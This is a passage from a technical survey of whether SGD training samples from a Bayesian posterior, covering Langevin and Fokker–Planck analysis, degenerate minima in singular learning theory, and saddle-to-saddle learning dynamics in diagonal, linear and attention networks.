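Runs in the toy model stopped at the 5+-gon even though the posterior favoured the 6-gon, perhaps because the runs were too short. SGD is noisy, and a noisy process that runs for long enough can settle into a stationary distribution, which here means a distribution over weights that further steps leave unchanged. When that distribution is the posterior, as it is for one idealized kind of noise, training is a slow way of sampling from the posterior.

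### Why Langevin dynamics samples from the posterior

Langevin dynamics on a function U at temperature T follows the equation

dw = −∇U(w) dt + √(2T) dB,

where B is Brownian motion, the continuous-time limit of a random walk. Imagine a large crowd of independent runs with density p(w,t). The gradient carries them downhill, which produces a current −p∇U. The noise carries them from crowded places to empty ones, which produces a current −T∇p. The density changes wherever more runs arrive than leave:

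∂p/∂t = ∇·(p∇U + T∇p).

This is the Fokker–Planck equation. Both currents cancel at every point if T∇p = −p∇U. Dividing by Tp gives ∇log p = −∇U/T, so

p(w) ∝ exp(−U(w)/T),

which is the Gibbs distribution of statistical physics. Now set U = nL_n − log φ and T = 1. The stationary law is φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)) up to normalization, which is the posterior. Dividing both U and T by n gives the same law, so the sample size acts as an inverse temperature.

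For noisy training to sample from the posterior, the noise must have the same strength everywhere. If T varies with w, the noise current is −∇(Tp) instead of −T∇p, and in one dimension the stationary density becomes (1/T(w)) exp(−∫U′/T dw). Runs then collect where the noise is weak, even if U is no lower there. If the noise also differs between directions, there may be no density for which the currents cancel.

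### What SGD needs in order to do the same

SGD gets its noise from the random choice of batches, so nothing guarantees that it has this form. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, worked out when SGD with a constant learning rate still samples from a posterior. They make four assumptions:

- The gradient noise is Gaussian, as the central limit theorem suggests for large batches.
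- Its covariance matrix C is roughly constant over the region that the run explores.
- A continuous-time equation approximates the discrete steps well.
- The run stays where the loss is quadratic, with a positive definite Hessian A.

They also assume that C has full rank, so that there is some noise in every direction. With learning rate η and batch size M, the stationary law is then a Gaussian centred on the minimum, whose covariance Σ solves

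AΣ + ΣA = (η/M) C.

The posterior near the same minimum is a Gaussian with covariance A⁻¹/n. In one dimension, SGD's stationary distribution matches it exactly if the learning rate η is 2M/(nC). In several dimensions, a single learning rate usually cannot match the posterior in every direction. Mandt and colleagues prove that multiplying each step by a matrix proportional to C⁻¹ makes SGD sample the exact posterior.

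Suppose C equals A, and A has eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. The stationary covariance of plain SGD is then η/2M times the identity matrix, so runs spread equally in both directions, while the posterior spreads ten times as far in the flat direction as in the steep one. As the smaller eigenvalue goes to zero, the posterior's spread in the flat direction grows without limit, the noise in that direction disappears, and the correcting matrix C⁻¹ diverges. The result therefore fails at the degenerate minima that singular learning theory was built for.

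The fourth assumption also confines the run to a single well, which leaves out transitions between phases. Mandt and colleagues divide a run into an early search, a fairly direct approach to an optimum, and a final phase of sampling around it. Most stages of learning happen during the search, but Mandt and colleagues write that their assumptions often fail there and that little can be said about it in general.

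Later work drops the assumption of a quadratic well. In *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?*, Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2024) prove that for a broad class of non-convex losses, SGD's long-run distribution resembles a Gibbs distribution with the step size as its temperature. The energy depends on the noise as well as the loss, so its minimum need not be the global minimum of the loss. They still assume that the noise covariance is positive definite everywhere.

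Even the network with two weights and output ab violates that assumption. Let k be the average over a batch of the target minus ab. One step of SGD replaces a with a + ηbk and b with b + ηak, so all the noise points in the direction (b,a). Squaring and subtracting gives

a² − b² → (a² − b²)(1 − η²k²).

The noise in the targets keeps k from settling at zero, so with a small learning rate a² − b² shrinks to zero. The long-run distribution of SGD in this network therefore lies on the lines a = b and a = −b. A posterior with a Gaussian prior has positive density everywhere in the plane at any temperature, so the long-run distribution is not such a posterior.

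Ziyin, Wang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent* that when a continuous symmetry makes the loss degenerate, gradient noise moves the weights systematically along the degenerate direction to a unique fixed point. *Stochastic Collapse* (2023) describes sets of weights that SGD cannot leave once it enters them, and shows that noise can attract runs to the sets that correspond to smaller subnetworks. Both effects favour simpler or more balanced networks, as a posterior might, but they come from the structure of the noise and don't require the stationary distribution to be Gibbs.

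### SGD as diffusion in a porous medium

Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025), in *Almost Bayesian*, try to extend the result of Mandt and colleagues to degenerate minima. They start from how far the weights travel in time t. In Brownian motion, this distance grows like t^(1/2). Late in training with SGD, it usually grows more slowly, like t^(1/d) with d above 2. Water seeping through soil spreads in the same way because it can move only through the pores.

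In their model, the pores are the regions of low loss, and the LLC λ is their fractal dimension. A second number, the spectral dimension d_s, describes how fast the diffusing weights fill the available space: the volume they have visited grows like t^(d_s/2). A relation from the physics of fractals then gives d = 2λ/d_s near critical points. At a chosen length scale ξ, the effective diffusion coefficient is

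D_ξ = ξ^(2 − 2λ/d_s).

They put this coefficient into a version of the Fokker–Planck equation with memory, which produces the slow spreading. In a steady state the memory term vanishes, and the currents cancel as they do for Langevin dynamics. Setting the constant in front of the gradient to 1, the steady state is

p_s(w) ∝ exp(−L_n(w)/D_ξ).

The likelihood of n samples is exp(−nL_n), so p_s is the likelihood raised to the power 1/(nD_ξ). Statisticians call a posterior tempered when its likelihood is raised to a power in this way. Here the power varies with the geometry because D_ξ depends on λ and d_s. Hennick and De Baerdemacker interpret this as a correction for how accessible a region is to SGD.

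The derivation requires D_ξ, and hence the LLC, to be roughly constant over the region. According to the paper, this tends to hold away from phase transitions. The derivation therefore gives the shape of the distribution within one phase, but not how mass is divided between two phases with different LLCs, and a posterior transition is a change in that division.

The derivation also assumes that a steady state exists. The abstract of the conference version adds "if it exists" and restricts the result to plain SGD. Hennick and De Baerdemacker note that label noise could keep the weights circulating without reaching equilibrium. They also show that if the distance travelled includes even a small term proportional to t, there is no stationary distribution unless the space is bounded.

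A third condition is that a single number can replace the matrix of diffusion coefficients. The proof takes this matrix to be η/M times the Hessian and shows that its distance from a multiple of the identity goes to zero as the learning rate shrinks or the batch size grows. But the matrix itself goes to zero in the same limit and the ratios between its eigenvalues don't change, so the noise gets weaker but stays just as uneven across directions.

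In the first of two sets of experiments, Hennick and De Baerdemacker fit the power law to the movement of weights in trained networks. For three small language models, the exponent is between 0.32 and 0.49, and the fit explains 98% of the variance. For three image classifiers, the fit explains nearly all of the variance, but the exponents are 0.004 or less. At 0.004, the distance grows by only about 3% between the first step and the two-thousandth.

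These fits support slow diffusion more than they support a role for the LLC. The spectral dimension d_s is calculated by multiplying the fitted exponent by 2λ, not measured separately. The theoretical bound d_s ≤ λ therefore only requires the exponent to be at most ½, so the fits would satisfy it with any estimate of λ.

The second part compares how much of SGD's distribution and how much of a posterior fall into each cluster of solutions. The SGD distribution came from training 500 copies of a small network to separate two interleaved half-moons of points. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 neurons, the data set had 512 points, and the batch size was 128. The posterior was approximated by sampling with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds Gaussian noise to each SGD step.

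Plain SGD solutions fell in one cluster more often than samples from the posterior did. After tempering with ξ = 0.5, the two distributions nearly coincided, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.009 (zero would mean identical distributions). However, the researchers chose ξ by fitting the theoretical distribution of SGD solutions to the observed one. They also started the SGLD chains at the SGD solutions with the lowest loss and LLC, so phases that SGD never found were unlikely to be included in the comparison. The direction of the correction is also unclear, because they say that a smaller LLC means faster diffusion, which follows from the formula only if ξ is above 1.

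### Drift along the set of minima

Larsson (2026), in *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, keeps the ideal noise and asks what happens before the process reaches its stationary law. The process is

dX = −β∇V(X) dt + √2 dB,

where V is a non-negative analytic loss and β is large. It starts at a point with V = 0. When β is large, the gradient prevents X from moving far from the zero set, but the noise can still push it along the set.

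Larsson divides the zero set into strata by each point's LLC λ and multiplicity m. One stratum is deeper, or more singular, than another if its λ is smaller, or if the λ values are equal and its m is larger. More volume lies near the points of a deeper stratum.

The simplest example with several strata is

V(x) = x₁^(2k₁) x₂^(2k₂),

whose zero set consists of the two coordinate axes. Suppose X starts on the x₁-axis, away from the origin. The argument has four steps.

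1. The loss is steep across the axis, so x₂ fluctuates quickly in a narrow range while x₁ changes slowly.
2. With x₁ held fixed, x₂ settles into the Gibbs distribution proportional to exp(−βV). The average of βV under this distribution is 1/(2k₂), whatever the value of x₁.
3. The drift of x₁ is −β ∂V/∂x₁, which equals −βV · 2k₁/x₁. Inserting the average from the second step gives −(k₁/k₂)/x₁.
4. The slow motion along the axis is therefore dx₁ ≈ −(k₁/k₂)(1/x₁) dt + √2 dB.

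The loss is zero all along the axis, but fluctuations across the axis create a pull towards the origin, because the valley is wider there and the fluctuations have more room. This pull grows without limit as x₁ approaches zero.

The equation in the fourth step describes a Bessel process of dimension 1 − k₁/k₂. For whole-number dimensions, a Bessel process is the distance of a Brownian motion from its starting point, but the equation is also defined for other dimensions. The process reaches zero and moves off again if the dimension is between 0 and 1, but stays at zero once it gets there if the dimension is zero or negative.

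If k₁ = 2 and k₂ = 1, then V = x₁⁴x₂². Away from the origin, λ is 1/2 on the x₁-axis and 1/4 on the x₂-axis. A process on the x₁-axis has dimension −1 and reaches the origin from a distance r in an average time of r²/2. It then continues along the x₂-axis, where its dimension is 1/2, and never returns to the x₁-axis. If k₁ = k₂, the process has dimension 0 on both axes and stops at the origin, which has the same λ as the axes but multiplicity 2.

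To treat general analytic losses, Larsson uses Dirichlet forms. The Dirichlet form of the process assigns to two test functions f and g the number

E_β(f,g) = ∫ ∇f·∇g e^(−βV) dx.

When g = f, the form E_β(f,g) measures how quickly f changes along the process. Over a short time t, the mean squared change of f(X), weighted by e^(−βV), is about 2t E_β(f,f). The form's values on all test functions determine the process.

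Larsson's theorem concerns test functions that vanish near all deeper strata and whose gradient is tangent to the stratum in question. For these, as β goes to infinity,

β^λ (log β)^(1−m) E_β(f,g) → ∫ ∇f·∇g dμ,

where the integral on the right runs over the stratum and μ is a measure on it. The scaling factor is the one in Watanabe's free energy formula, with β in place of n. In the example, integrating exp(−βV) over x₂ gives a constant times β^(−1/(2k₂)) |x₁|^(−k₁/k₂). The power of β is the scaling and the power of |x₁| is the density of μ.

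The limiting form belongs to a continuous random process on the stratum. This process can exit its stratum only by reaching a deeper one or by leaving the domain under study. This suggests that, for small learning rates, X descends through increasingly singular strata until it reaches the deepest one connected to its starting point.

This remains a suggestion because Larsson proves only that the forms converge for fixed test functions. That is weaker than weak convergence, which requires the random paths to approach those of a limiting process in distribution. The theorem also gives a separate process for each stratum and does not join them into a single process that continues after moving from one stratum to the next.

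The theorem assumes noise that is equally strong in all directions. Larsson names noise whose covariance equals the Hessian as a particularly interesting case that the method doesn't cover. The theorem also doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose loss isn't analytic.

The theorem also takes a limit in the learning rate, with β = 1/η, for the loss on one fixed data set, whereas singular learning theory takes a limit in the sample size and uses the population loss. Larsson describes connecting the two rigorously as an open problem. The similarity between β^λ and n^λ is not enough to connect them, because collecting more data also changes the loss function.

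### Two directions for the LLC

The LLC rises during training in the toy model of superposition but falls in Larsson's theorem. The two results are compatible because the first compares points with different losses and the second compares points with the same loss.

When a move lowers the loss, the crossing equation has a solution at large n only if the move also raises the LLC. Along a set of constant loss, ΔL is zero, so if we ignore constants, the point with the smaller LLC has the lower free energy at every n above 1, and there is no critical sample size.

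A run could therefore follow a sawtooth, with the LLC jumping up when the loss drops and falling gradually while the loss stays level. Gradient descent lowers the loss in on the order of 1/η steps, while Larsson's drift takes on the order of 1/η² steps. For η = 0.01, that is about 100 steps compared with 10,000.

This could explain the late training stages of the regression transformer, in which the estimated LLC fell while the loss hardly changed. But nobody has shown that the weights were moving along a set of minima in those stages, or that noise was moving them.

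### Where SGD gets stuck

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* (Corlouer, 2024) directly tests whether SGD ends up where the posterior concentrates. The models have one or two weights and output Q(w)x, where Q is a polynomial and x is a Gaussian input. The targets are pure noise, so the best output is zero and the loss is Q² up to constants. The LLCs in the table follow this field's convention and are half the values Corlouer reports.

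| Loss | Where the posterior concentrates for large n | The competing minimum | What SGD did |
|---|---|---|---|
| (w + w₀)²(w − w₀)⁴ | w₀ (LLC 1/4) | −w₀ (LLC 1/2) | left −w₀ for w₀ |
| (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴ | w₀ (LLC 1/6) | −w₀ (LLC 1/4) | stayed at −w₀ if it started nearby |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁² | origin (LLC 1/3) | line w₁ = 0 (LLC 1/2) | moved along the line towards the origin |
| (w₁² + w₂²)²w₁⁴ | origin (LLC 1/4, multiplicity 2) | line w₁ = 0 (LLC 1/4, multiplicity 1) | stopped on the line |

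This follows from the form of the gradient, which on a batch is −∇Q(w) times the average of x(y − Q(w)x), where y is the target. If ∇Q is zero, the gradient is zero for every batch, and SGD cannot move. At a minimum, where Q = 0, both the covariance of the noise and the Hessian are proportional to the matrix ∇Q∇Qᵀ, so a direction without curvature also has no noise. Corlouer derives this for models that are linear in the input, and notes that experiments with other networks have found a similar proportionality.

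In the third example, Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁. On the line w₁ = 0 its gradient is (w₂², 0), so the noise pushes a run off the line. Off the line, the slope of the loss has a component towards the origin, and the run zigzags inwards. It slows down as it approaches, and the 1,000 runs had not reached the origin after 5,000 steps. In the fourth example, Q = (w₁² + w₂²)w₁² has zero gradient along the whole line, so runs that started on it could not move. Runs that started elsewhere also approached the line and then stopped.

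With Langevin noise, the same averaging as in Larsson's example would give a Bessel process along the line. The density of μ there is proportional to |w₂|⁻² in the third example, which corresponds to dimension −1, and to |w₂|⁻¹ in the fourth, which corresponds to dimension 0. Both processes would reach the origin and stay there. So in the fourth example, the shape of the minibatch noise keeps SGD from doing the same.

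The disagreement with the posterior in that example is smaller than the table suggests, because the line and the origin differ only in multiplicity. If the posterior is restricted to the part of the line within distance 1 of the origin, numerical integration at n = 5,000 puts about 15% of its mass within distance 0.1 of the origin. An even spread would put 10% there. The share reaches 50% only at around n = 10¹³. The second example is a better counterexample because the LLCs differ, although a barrier also separates its two minima.

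The success in the first example also needs a qualification, because the learning rate was close to the limit of stability. Corlouer did 10,000 runs with w₀ = 1.8 and a learning rate of 0.01, and almost all runs that had been near −w₀ left it within 500 steps. The curvature at −w₀ is (2w₀)⁴ ≈ 168, so the learning rate times the curvature is 1.68. When this product reaches 2, gradient descent overshoots so far that it cannot stay at a minimum even without noise.

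Runs escaped only when the learning rate was above about 0.007 and w₀ was above about 1.6. Raising w₀ made escape easier, even though it makes the barrier higher as well as the minimum sharper. Under Langevin dynamics at a fixed temperature, a higher barrier makes escape much slower. SGD reached the minimum with the lower LLC, which the posterior also favors at large n, but probably because the other minimum was nearly unstable at that step size.

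These toy models have at most two weights, and real networks have saddles with some curved directions along which noise can act. Still, the toy models rule out a general theorem that SGD always ends where the posterior concentrates.

### Why the order of the limits matters

Even with ideal noise, the stationary distribution describes the process only after a long enough time, which depends on the temperature. An example is the earlier loss (w − w₀)⁶(w + w₀)⁴, now with Langevin dynamics instead of SGD, starting at −w₀.

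If time goes to infinity at a fixed β, and β goes to infinity afterwards, the process first converges to its Gibbs law. The ratio of the mass near w₀ to the mass near −w₀ then grows like β^(1/4 − 1/6) = β^(1/12), so all the mass ends up at w₀, although β must grow by a factor of 4,096 for the ratio to double. If β goes to infinity first, the noise becomes too weak to carry the process over the barrier in any fixed time, and the process stays at −w₀ however long one then waits. The two limits give opposite answers because the time needed to cross the barrier grows exponentially with β.

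The same thing happens in Larsson's setting, where β goes to infinity first. The suggested limit process reaches the deepest stratum connected to its starting point, but the Gibbs law at large β concentrates on the deepest stratum overall.

In SGD, the step size acts as the temperature. Azizian and colleagues point out that continuous-time equations closely approximate SGD over any fixed period as the step size goes to zero. But the time these equations take to reach their stationary distribution grows exponentially in the same limit, so the approximation does not in general describe SGD's long-run behavior.

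Any preference that comes from a region's volume also disappears without noise. In *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) derive from a stationary law that networks tend to learn fastest in the directions that the most weight settings can realize. This tendency grows with the noise and vanishes in the deterministic limit.

Phases are distinct only if n is large enough for the posterior to concentrate around a few critical points. In Langevin dynamics a large n means a low temperature, and a run takes longest to reach the posterior at low temperatures. A run of realistic length is therefore least likely to have sampled all the phases when the theory separates them most clearly.

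### What a stationary law leaves out

A posterior can still describe where training ends. In *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026), Lavie, Fischer and colleagues calculated the posterior for a one-layer attention network that learns to copy the previous token in a sequence. With standard softmax attention, when the training set reaches about 300 sequences, the posterior jumps from networks that attend equally to all positions to networks that copy. Networks trained with Adam, an adaptive variant of SGD, and samples from SGLD switched at the same training-set size. The results for a simpler linear form of attention also agree with the theory, but they include only the Adam runs that reached the global minimum.

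This is good evidence that the posterior can predict the outcome of ordinary training. But each point on these curves is the end of a separate run on a data set of a given size, so the result does not imply that a single run passes through the same states in the same order.

A training run with constant noise approaches a single stationary distribution. A sequence of posterior phases corresponds to a sequence of these distributions at falling temperatures. A run could follow that sequence if its noise fell slowly enough, but the theorems discussed here cover only runs with constant noise.

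One also cannot infer the stages of training from the stationary distribution. In Langevin dynamics, the probability currents cancel in the stationary state, so transitions from phase A to phase B are as frequent as transitions from B to A, and neither phase comes first. The distribution also puts little probability near saddles, even though the plateau of the two-weight network occurs at one. Azizian and colleagues prove that, in the long run, SGD visits any group of saddles exponentially less often than some group of minima.

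Processes with the same stationary law can learn in opposite orders. In the earlier network with two pairs of weights, the first pair was halfway to its target at about t = 6.9 and the second at about t = 13.1. If the first pair is slowed to a quarter of its original speed, it reaches the halfway point at about t = 27.6, after the second.

One can make the same change in Langevin dynamics by multiplying the gradient for the first pair by 1/4 and its noise by 1/2. This leaves both the stationary law and the posterior at each sample size unchanged. At temperatures far below 10⁻⁶, the square of the starting weights, the noise hardly affects the times above, so the order reverses here too. A theorem about the order of stages therefore needs information about the relative speeds of different weights, which the posterior does not contain.

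## The view that gradient dynamics explains the stages without a posterior

The equations of gradient flow include the relative speeds of the weights, which a posterior leaves out. For a few kinds of network, mathematicians have used these equations to work out which saddles a training run visits, in what order and when. Their theorems start from the initial weights and a fixed data set, so the sample size never changes. They involve no prior and no volumes of parameter space. If similar theorems held for all networks, they would explain the stages of training without a posterior.

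### A theorem about jumps between saddles

Pesme and Flammarion proved the most detailed result of this kind in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2023). A diagonal linear network predicts a number from d input features as c₁x₁ + … + c_d x_d, but stores each coefficient as a product of two weights, c_i = u_i v_i. The earlier four-weight network is an example with two uncorrelated features. The loss L is the squared error on the data set.

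Every critical point of this network is either a global minimum or a saddle. At a saddle, some coefficients are zero and the rest fit the data as well as possible without them.

Let g_i = −∂L/∂c_i be the pull on coefficient i, which is positive if raising c_i would lower the loss. By the chain rule, du_i/dt = g_i v_i and dv_i/dt = g_i u_i, so u_i² − v_i² never changes. Starting from u_i = √2 α and v_i = 0, the solution is

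c_i = α² sinh(2θ_i), with dθ_i/dt = g_i.

The variable θ_i adds up the pull over the whole run. If α is small, the coefficient is negligible until |θ_i| comes close to ln(1/α), and then it grows very fast. The rescaled variables q_i = θ_i/ln(1/α) and τ = t/ln(1/α) satisfy dq_i/dτ = g_i. As α goes to zero, q_i stays between −1 and 1, and the coefficient can be positive only at q_i = 1, can be negative only at q_i = −1, and must be zero in between.

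These rules determine the whole run, which starts with every c_i and q_i at zero:

1. Calculate the pulls at the current saddle.
2. Let each q_i change at the rate g_i until one that was not already at that limit reaches 1 or −1.
3. Refit the coefficients to minimize L. Those with q_i = 1 may not be negative, those with q_i = −1 may not be positive, and the others must be zero.
4. Repeat until all the pulls are zero.

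Pesme and Flammarion prove that, as α goes to zero, gradient flow on the clock τ converges to the process that jumps from one of these saddles to the next. The convergence is uniform on any closed, bounded time interval that contains no jump. The only condition on the data is that the features are in general position, which is almost always true of data from a continuous distribution. The loss falls at every jump, and the process ends at the solution with the smallest sum of |c_i| among those with the lowest loss.

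For the four-weight network, with target strengths 1 and 0.5, the algorithm gives jumps at τ = 1 and τ = 2. With α = 0.001, these correspond to t = 6.9 and 13.8, close to the exact half-way times of 6.9 and 13.1. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, and in experiments the agreement worsened quickly after each saddle.

### Two features and three jumps

Pesme and Flammarion illustrate the algorithm with two correlated features and the target coefficients (−0.2, 2). Take

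L = ½(c − c*)ᵀA(c − c*), where A has rows (1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.1).

(The paper prints −0.2 as the last entry of A, which is impossible for a sum of squares; 0.1 gives the saddles it lists. Its loss is half of this one, which only doubles the times.)

| Coefficients | Loss | Pulls | q on arrival | Arrival time τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.14 | (0.2, 0.16) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| (0.2, 0) | 0.12 | (0, 0.12) | (1, 0.8) | 5 |
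| (0, 1.6) | 0.012 | (−0.12, 0) | (1, 1) | 6.67 |
| (−0.2, 2) | 0 | (0, 0) | (−1, 1) | 23.33 |

The first feature has the stronger pull at the start, so its coefficient becomes active first, with the wrong sign. The second coefficient becomes active at τ = 6.67. The run can't then go straight to the target, because the first coefficient can't be negative while q₁ is 1. The best fit under this restriction sets the first coefficient back to zero. That coefficient can't take its correct sign until q₁ has moved from 1 to −1, which is why the third plateau lasts so long.

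The middle jump cuts the loss tenfold without adding an active coefficient. If complexity is the number of active coefficients, (0.2, 0) and (0, 1.6) are equally complex, and with equal constants the crossing equation has no solution, even though the run stops at both points.

The algorithm is closely related to the lasso, a standard statistical method that does have a Bayesian interpretation. The lasso minimizes L plus a penalty of κ times the sum of |c_i|. With κ = 1/n, its solution is the most probable point of a posterior with log-likelihood −nL and a prior that falls off exponentially with |c_i|. Pesme and Flammarion note that their equation for the run would be the lasso's with κ = 1/τ if it used only the current pull instead of the sum of all past pulls.

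In the example, the lasso activates the first feature at 1/κ = 5 and the second at 6.67, exactly when the run does. It then drops the first feature at 8.33 and brings it back with the opposite sign at 25. Between these events its coefficients change continuously, whereas the run's jump. So something like a posterior with n = τ follows the run closely here, but differs from it because it does not depend on earlier pulls. It is also a single most probable point, which need not lie where most of the posterior mass is.

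### The current saddle does not determine the next one

In Pesme and Flammarion's algorithm, each step depends on the accumulated pulls. This contradicts what they describe as a common belief, that a run leaves each saddle in the direction in which the loss curves downward most strongly. If that were so, the saddle alone would determine where the run goes next.

Three features are enough to show the difference. Suppose each has an average square of 1, the first two have a correlation of 0.7, and the third is uncorrelated with both. Let the pulls at the origin be (1, 0.8, 0.2).

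At τ = 1 the run jumps to the coefficients (1, 0, 0), with q = (1, 0.8, 0.2). The pulls there are (0, 0.1, 0.2), so the loss curves downward most strongly in the direction of the third feature. But q₂ is 0.2 short of 1, which takes 2 units of time to cover, and q₃ is 0.8 short, which takes 4. The second feature therefore becomes active first, and the run jumps to about (0.86, 0.20, 0).

The network may already have learned a positive coefficient for the first feature from other data. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) extends the algorithm to such cases. It holds the pretrained coefficients fixed while taking the initial difference u_i² − v_i² to zero. In this limit, q_i starts at 1 or −1 for each inherited coefficient, according to its sign, and at 0 for the others. The network then refits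 the inherited coefficients at once, so their original sizes affect neither the saddles nor the jump times. If an inherited coefficient has the wrong sign, its q_i must move by 2 instead of 1, so it can take longer to learn than a missing one.

The convergence proof carries over if we add one assumption, that at every stage there are fewer coefficients with q_i = ±1 than data points. Declèves and colleagues use the result to show that, with enough data, a noisy run recovers all the missing features before it picks up a new irrelevant one.

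In the three-feature example, the pretrained network also goes to (1, 0, 0) first, but with q = (1, 0, 0). The second feature now needs 10 units of time and the third needs 5, so the run continues to (1, 0, 0.2). The two runs have the same data and pass through the same saddle, but they reach different saddles next.

Gradient flow depends only on the current weights, so past pulls can affect later training only through them. Their effect is recorded in the sizes of the weights that haven't grown yet, which are of order α^(1−|q_i|). With α = 10⁻¹⁰, the first run arrives at (1, 0, 0) with weights of about 0.007 for the second feature and 7 × 10⁻⁹ for the third. Both go to zero with α, but the second feature's weights start growing from a larger size.

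A posterior can't distinguish between these two runs, which differ only in their starting weights. With the number of active coefficients as the measure of complexity and equal constants, it would favour the order of the pretrained run. The saddles (0.86, 0.20, 0) and (1, 0, 0.2) have two active coefficients each, but their losses are 0.020 and 0.0098, so the first never dominates. The run from small weights visits it anyway, which violates the set form of the missing theorem. (The count of coefficients is only a stand-in here, because saddles have no LLC.)

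### Deeper networks and matrices

In *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) extend the theorem to networks that store each coefficient as a product of three or more weights. They prove that, as the starting weights shrink, the run passes arbitrarily close to every point on a similar list.

On this view, the pull on a feature sets its speed, and its starting weights determine the distance it must cover before its coefficient becomes noticeable. The feature with the shortest remaining travel time becomes active next, and the others continue from where they were. In a three-layer network, the travel time grows like 1/α instead of ln(1/α). The distance also depends on the relative sizes of a feature's starting weights, so two runs with the same overall starting scale can learn features in different orders.

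*Incremental Learning in Mirror Flows* (Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien, 2026) studies a broader class of processes in which one variable accumulates the gradient, as q does, and a fixed rule turns it into the model's coefficients. The limiting process minimizes the loss over a set of allowed solutions that changes as this variable moves. When the unknown is a matrix instead of a list of coefficients, the matrix gains rank in jumps but also keeps changing slowly between them, so the run has stages but no fixed points where it waits. Berthier and Pillaud-Vivien therefore warn against extrapolating from diagonal networks to other architectures.

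For ordinary linear networks, which multiply full matrices, the results are less complete. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021) proves that a training run starting from very small weights goes from the saddle at the origin to a saddle of rank one. Experiments support the conjecture that the run then visits saddles of increasing rank.

*Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (Martin, Bach and Biroli, 2026) considers uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. The first layer starts as a random matrix of small scale and the second at zero. The network first aligns with the directions it has to learn, while the loss stays at its initial value. Much later, the strengths of these directions grow, the largest first. If ρ is half the squared scale of the starting weights, then at time t = τ log(1/ρ) the network has learned every singular value of the target above 1/(2τ),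 as far as its rank allows.

When the dimensions are finite, the network learns in separate jumps between saddles. As the input, hidden and output dimensions grow together, the jumps get closer together and merge into a continuous process. A very large network of this kind might therefore have no distinct plateaus to compare with posterior phases, even though it still learns in a definite order.

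There are partial results for networks with nonlinear units. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) follows gradient flow from small weights as both neurons turn in the same direction, grow together until they reach a saddle, and then separate. In *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, Kumar and Haupt (2025) study deeper networks near saddles where some neurons have zero weights. They prove that a run starting close enough to such a saddle stays nearby for a long time, while the small weights settle on a direction without growing much. In experiments, the run then moves to another saddle of the same type, but they describe a proof for all of training as an open problem.

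### A mechanism for many architectures

*Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains a Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2026) looks for what these cases have in common. It considers layers that add up the contributions of similar units, which can be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads, and proves two facts about gradient flow for all such layers.

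A wide network inherits the critical points of a narrower one. If we copy one unit of a narrow network at a critical point and divide its outgoing weights between the original and the copy, the wider network computes the same function and its gradient is also zero. Adding a unit with zero weights often works too. Under mild conditions, the best solution of a narrow network becomes a saddle of the wider one.

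The other concerns invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights that gradient flow never leaves. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so their weights stay equal and the network behaves as if it had one unit fewer. Proportional weights are enough for ReLU units, and any linear dependence among the weights is enough for linear units.

In each transition, the run leaves a saddle at which the network acts as if it had h units. If the run then stays close to a manifold on which the network acts as if it had h + 1 units, it approaches a critical point on that manifold, and the process repeats. In linear networks each stage adds rank, in ReLU networks it adds a bend in the function, and in attention layers it adds a head.

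The theorems establish that these critical points and manifolds exist, but not that a training run follows them in sequence. To argue that it does, Zhang, Saxe and Latham use approximate equations for two-layer networks near a saddle, and they call the argument heuristic. They find two reasons why a run might add only one unit, or one direction, at a time.

Linear networks learn in stages because the weights grow faster along stronger correlations in the data, as they do in the four-weight network. When the weights along the strongest correlation have grown from ε to about 1, those along the second strongest have reached about ε^(1−s₂/s₁), where s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the two correlations. For ε = 10⁻⁴ and s₂ = s₁/2 this is only 0.01, so the network is still close to rank one.

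In networks whose units respond quadratically to their weights, such as linear self-attention, the stages arise because small differences at initialization separate the units by a whole stage. The simplest equation of this kind is dv/dt = v², whose solution becomes infinite at t = 1/v(0). A unit that starts at 0.010 diverges at t = 100, and one that starts at 0.008 diverges at t = 125. When the first reaches 1, the second is still at about 0.04.

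Simulations are consistent with this distinction. When all the correlations had equal strength, the linear network had only its initial plateau, while linear self-attention kept its plateaus, though they were shorter. Adding attention heads also shortened the plateaus, because the largest random starting values are closer together when there are more heads. Widening the linear network had little effect.

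The second kind of stage is harder to match with a posterior. If several directions are equally strong and contribute independently, the posterior begins to favour learning them all at the same sample size. This gives no reason to expect them to be added one at a time in an order set by the random starting weights, as happens when self-attention is trained.

On this account, the mechanism should also fail in some networks. A tanh unit is almost linear for small weights, so a tanh network starts out like a linear one and develops weights of rank one. But tanh networks don't in general stay at rank one, so nothing guides the run to the next saddle. Zhang, Saxe and Latham expect that tanh networks, and networks with large random starting weights, usually have no saddle-to-saddle dynamics.

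### Minibatch noise mostly changes the timing

All these results are for gradient flow, but people train networks with SGD. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies the effect of minibatch noise by calculating its exact covariance and using it in a continuous-time model. In this model, each singular direction of the target follows its own stochastic equation if the layers have balanced weights and are aligned with those directions.

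Let w be the strength the network has learned in one direction and s the target strength. In a two-layer network with noiseless targets, the variance of the noise in that direction is proportional to

w²(s − w)².

The noise in a given direction is zero when the network has learned nothing in that direction, largest at w = s/2, in the middle of the transition, and zero again once learning is complete. Because it is almost absent on the plateau before the transition, it does little to push a run off a saddle.

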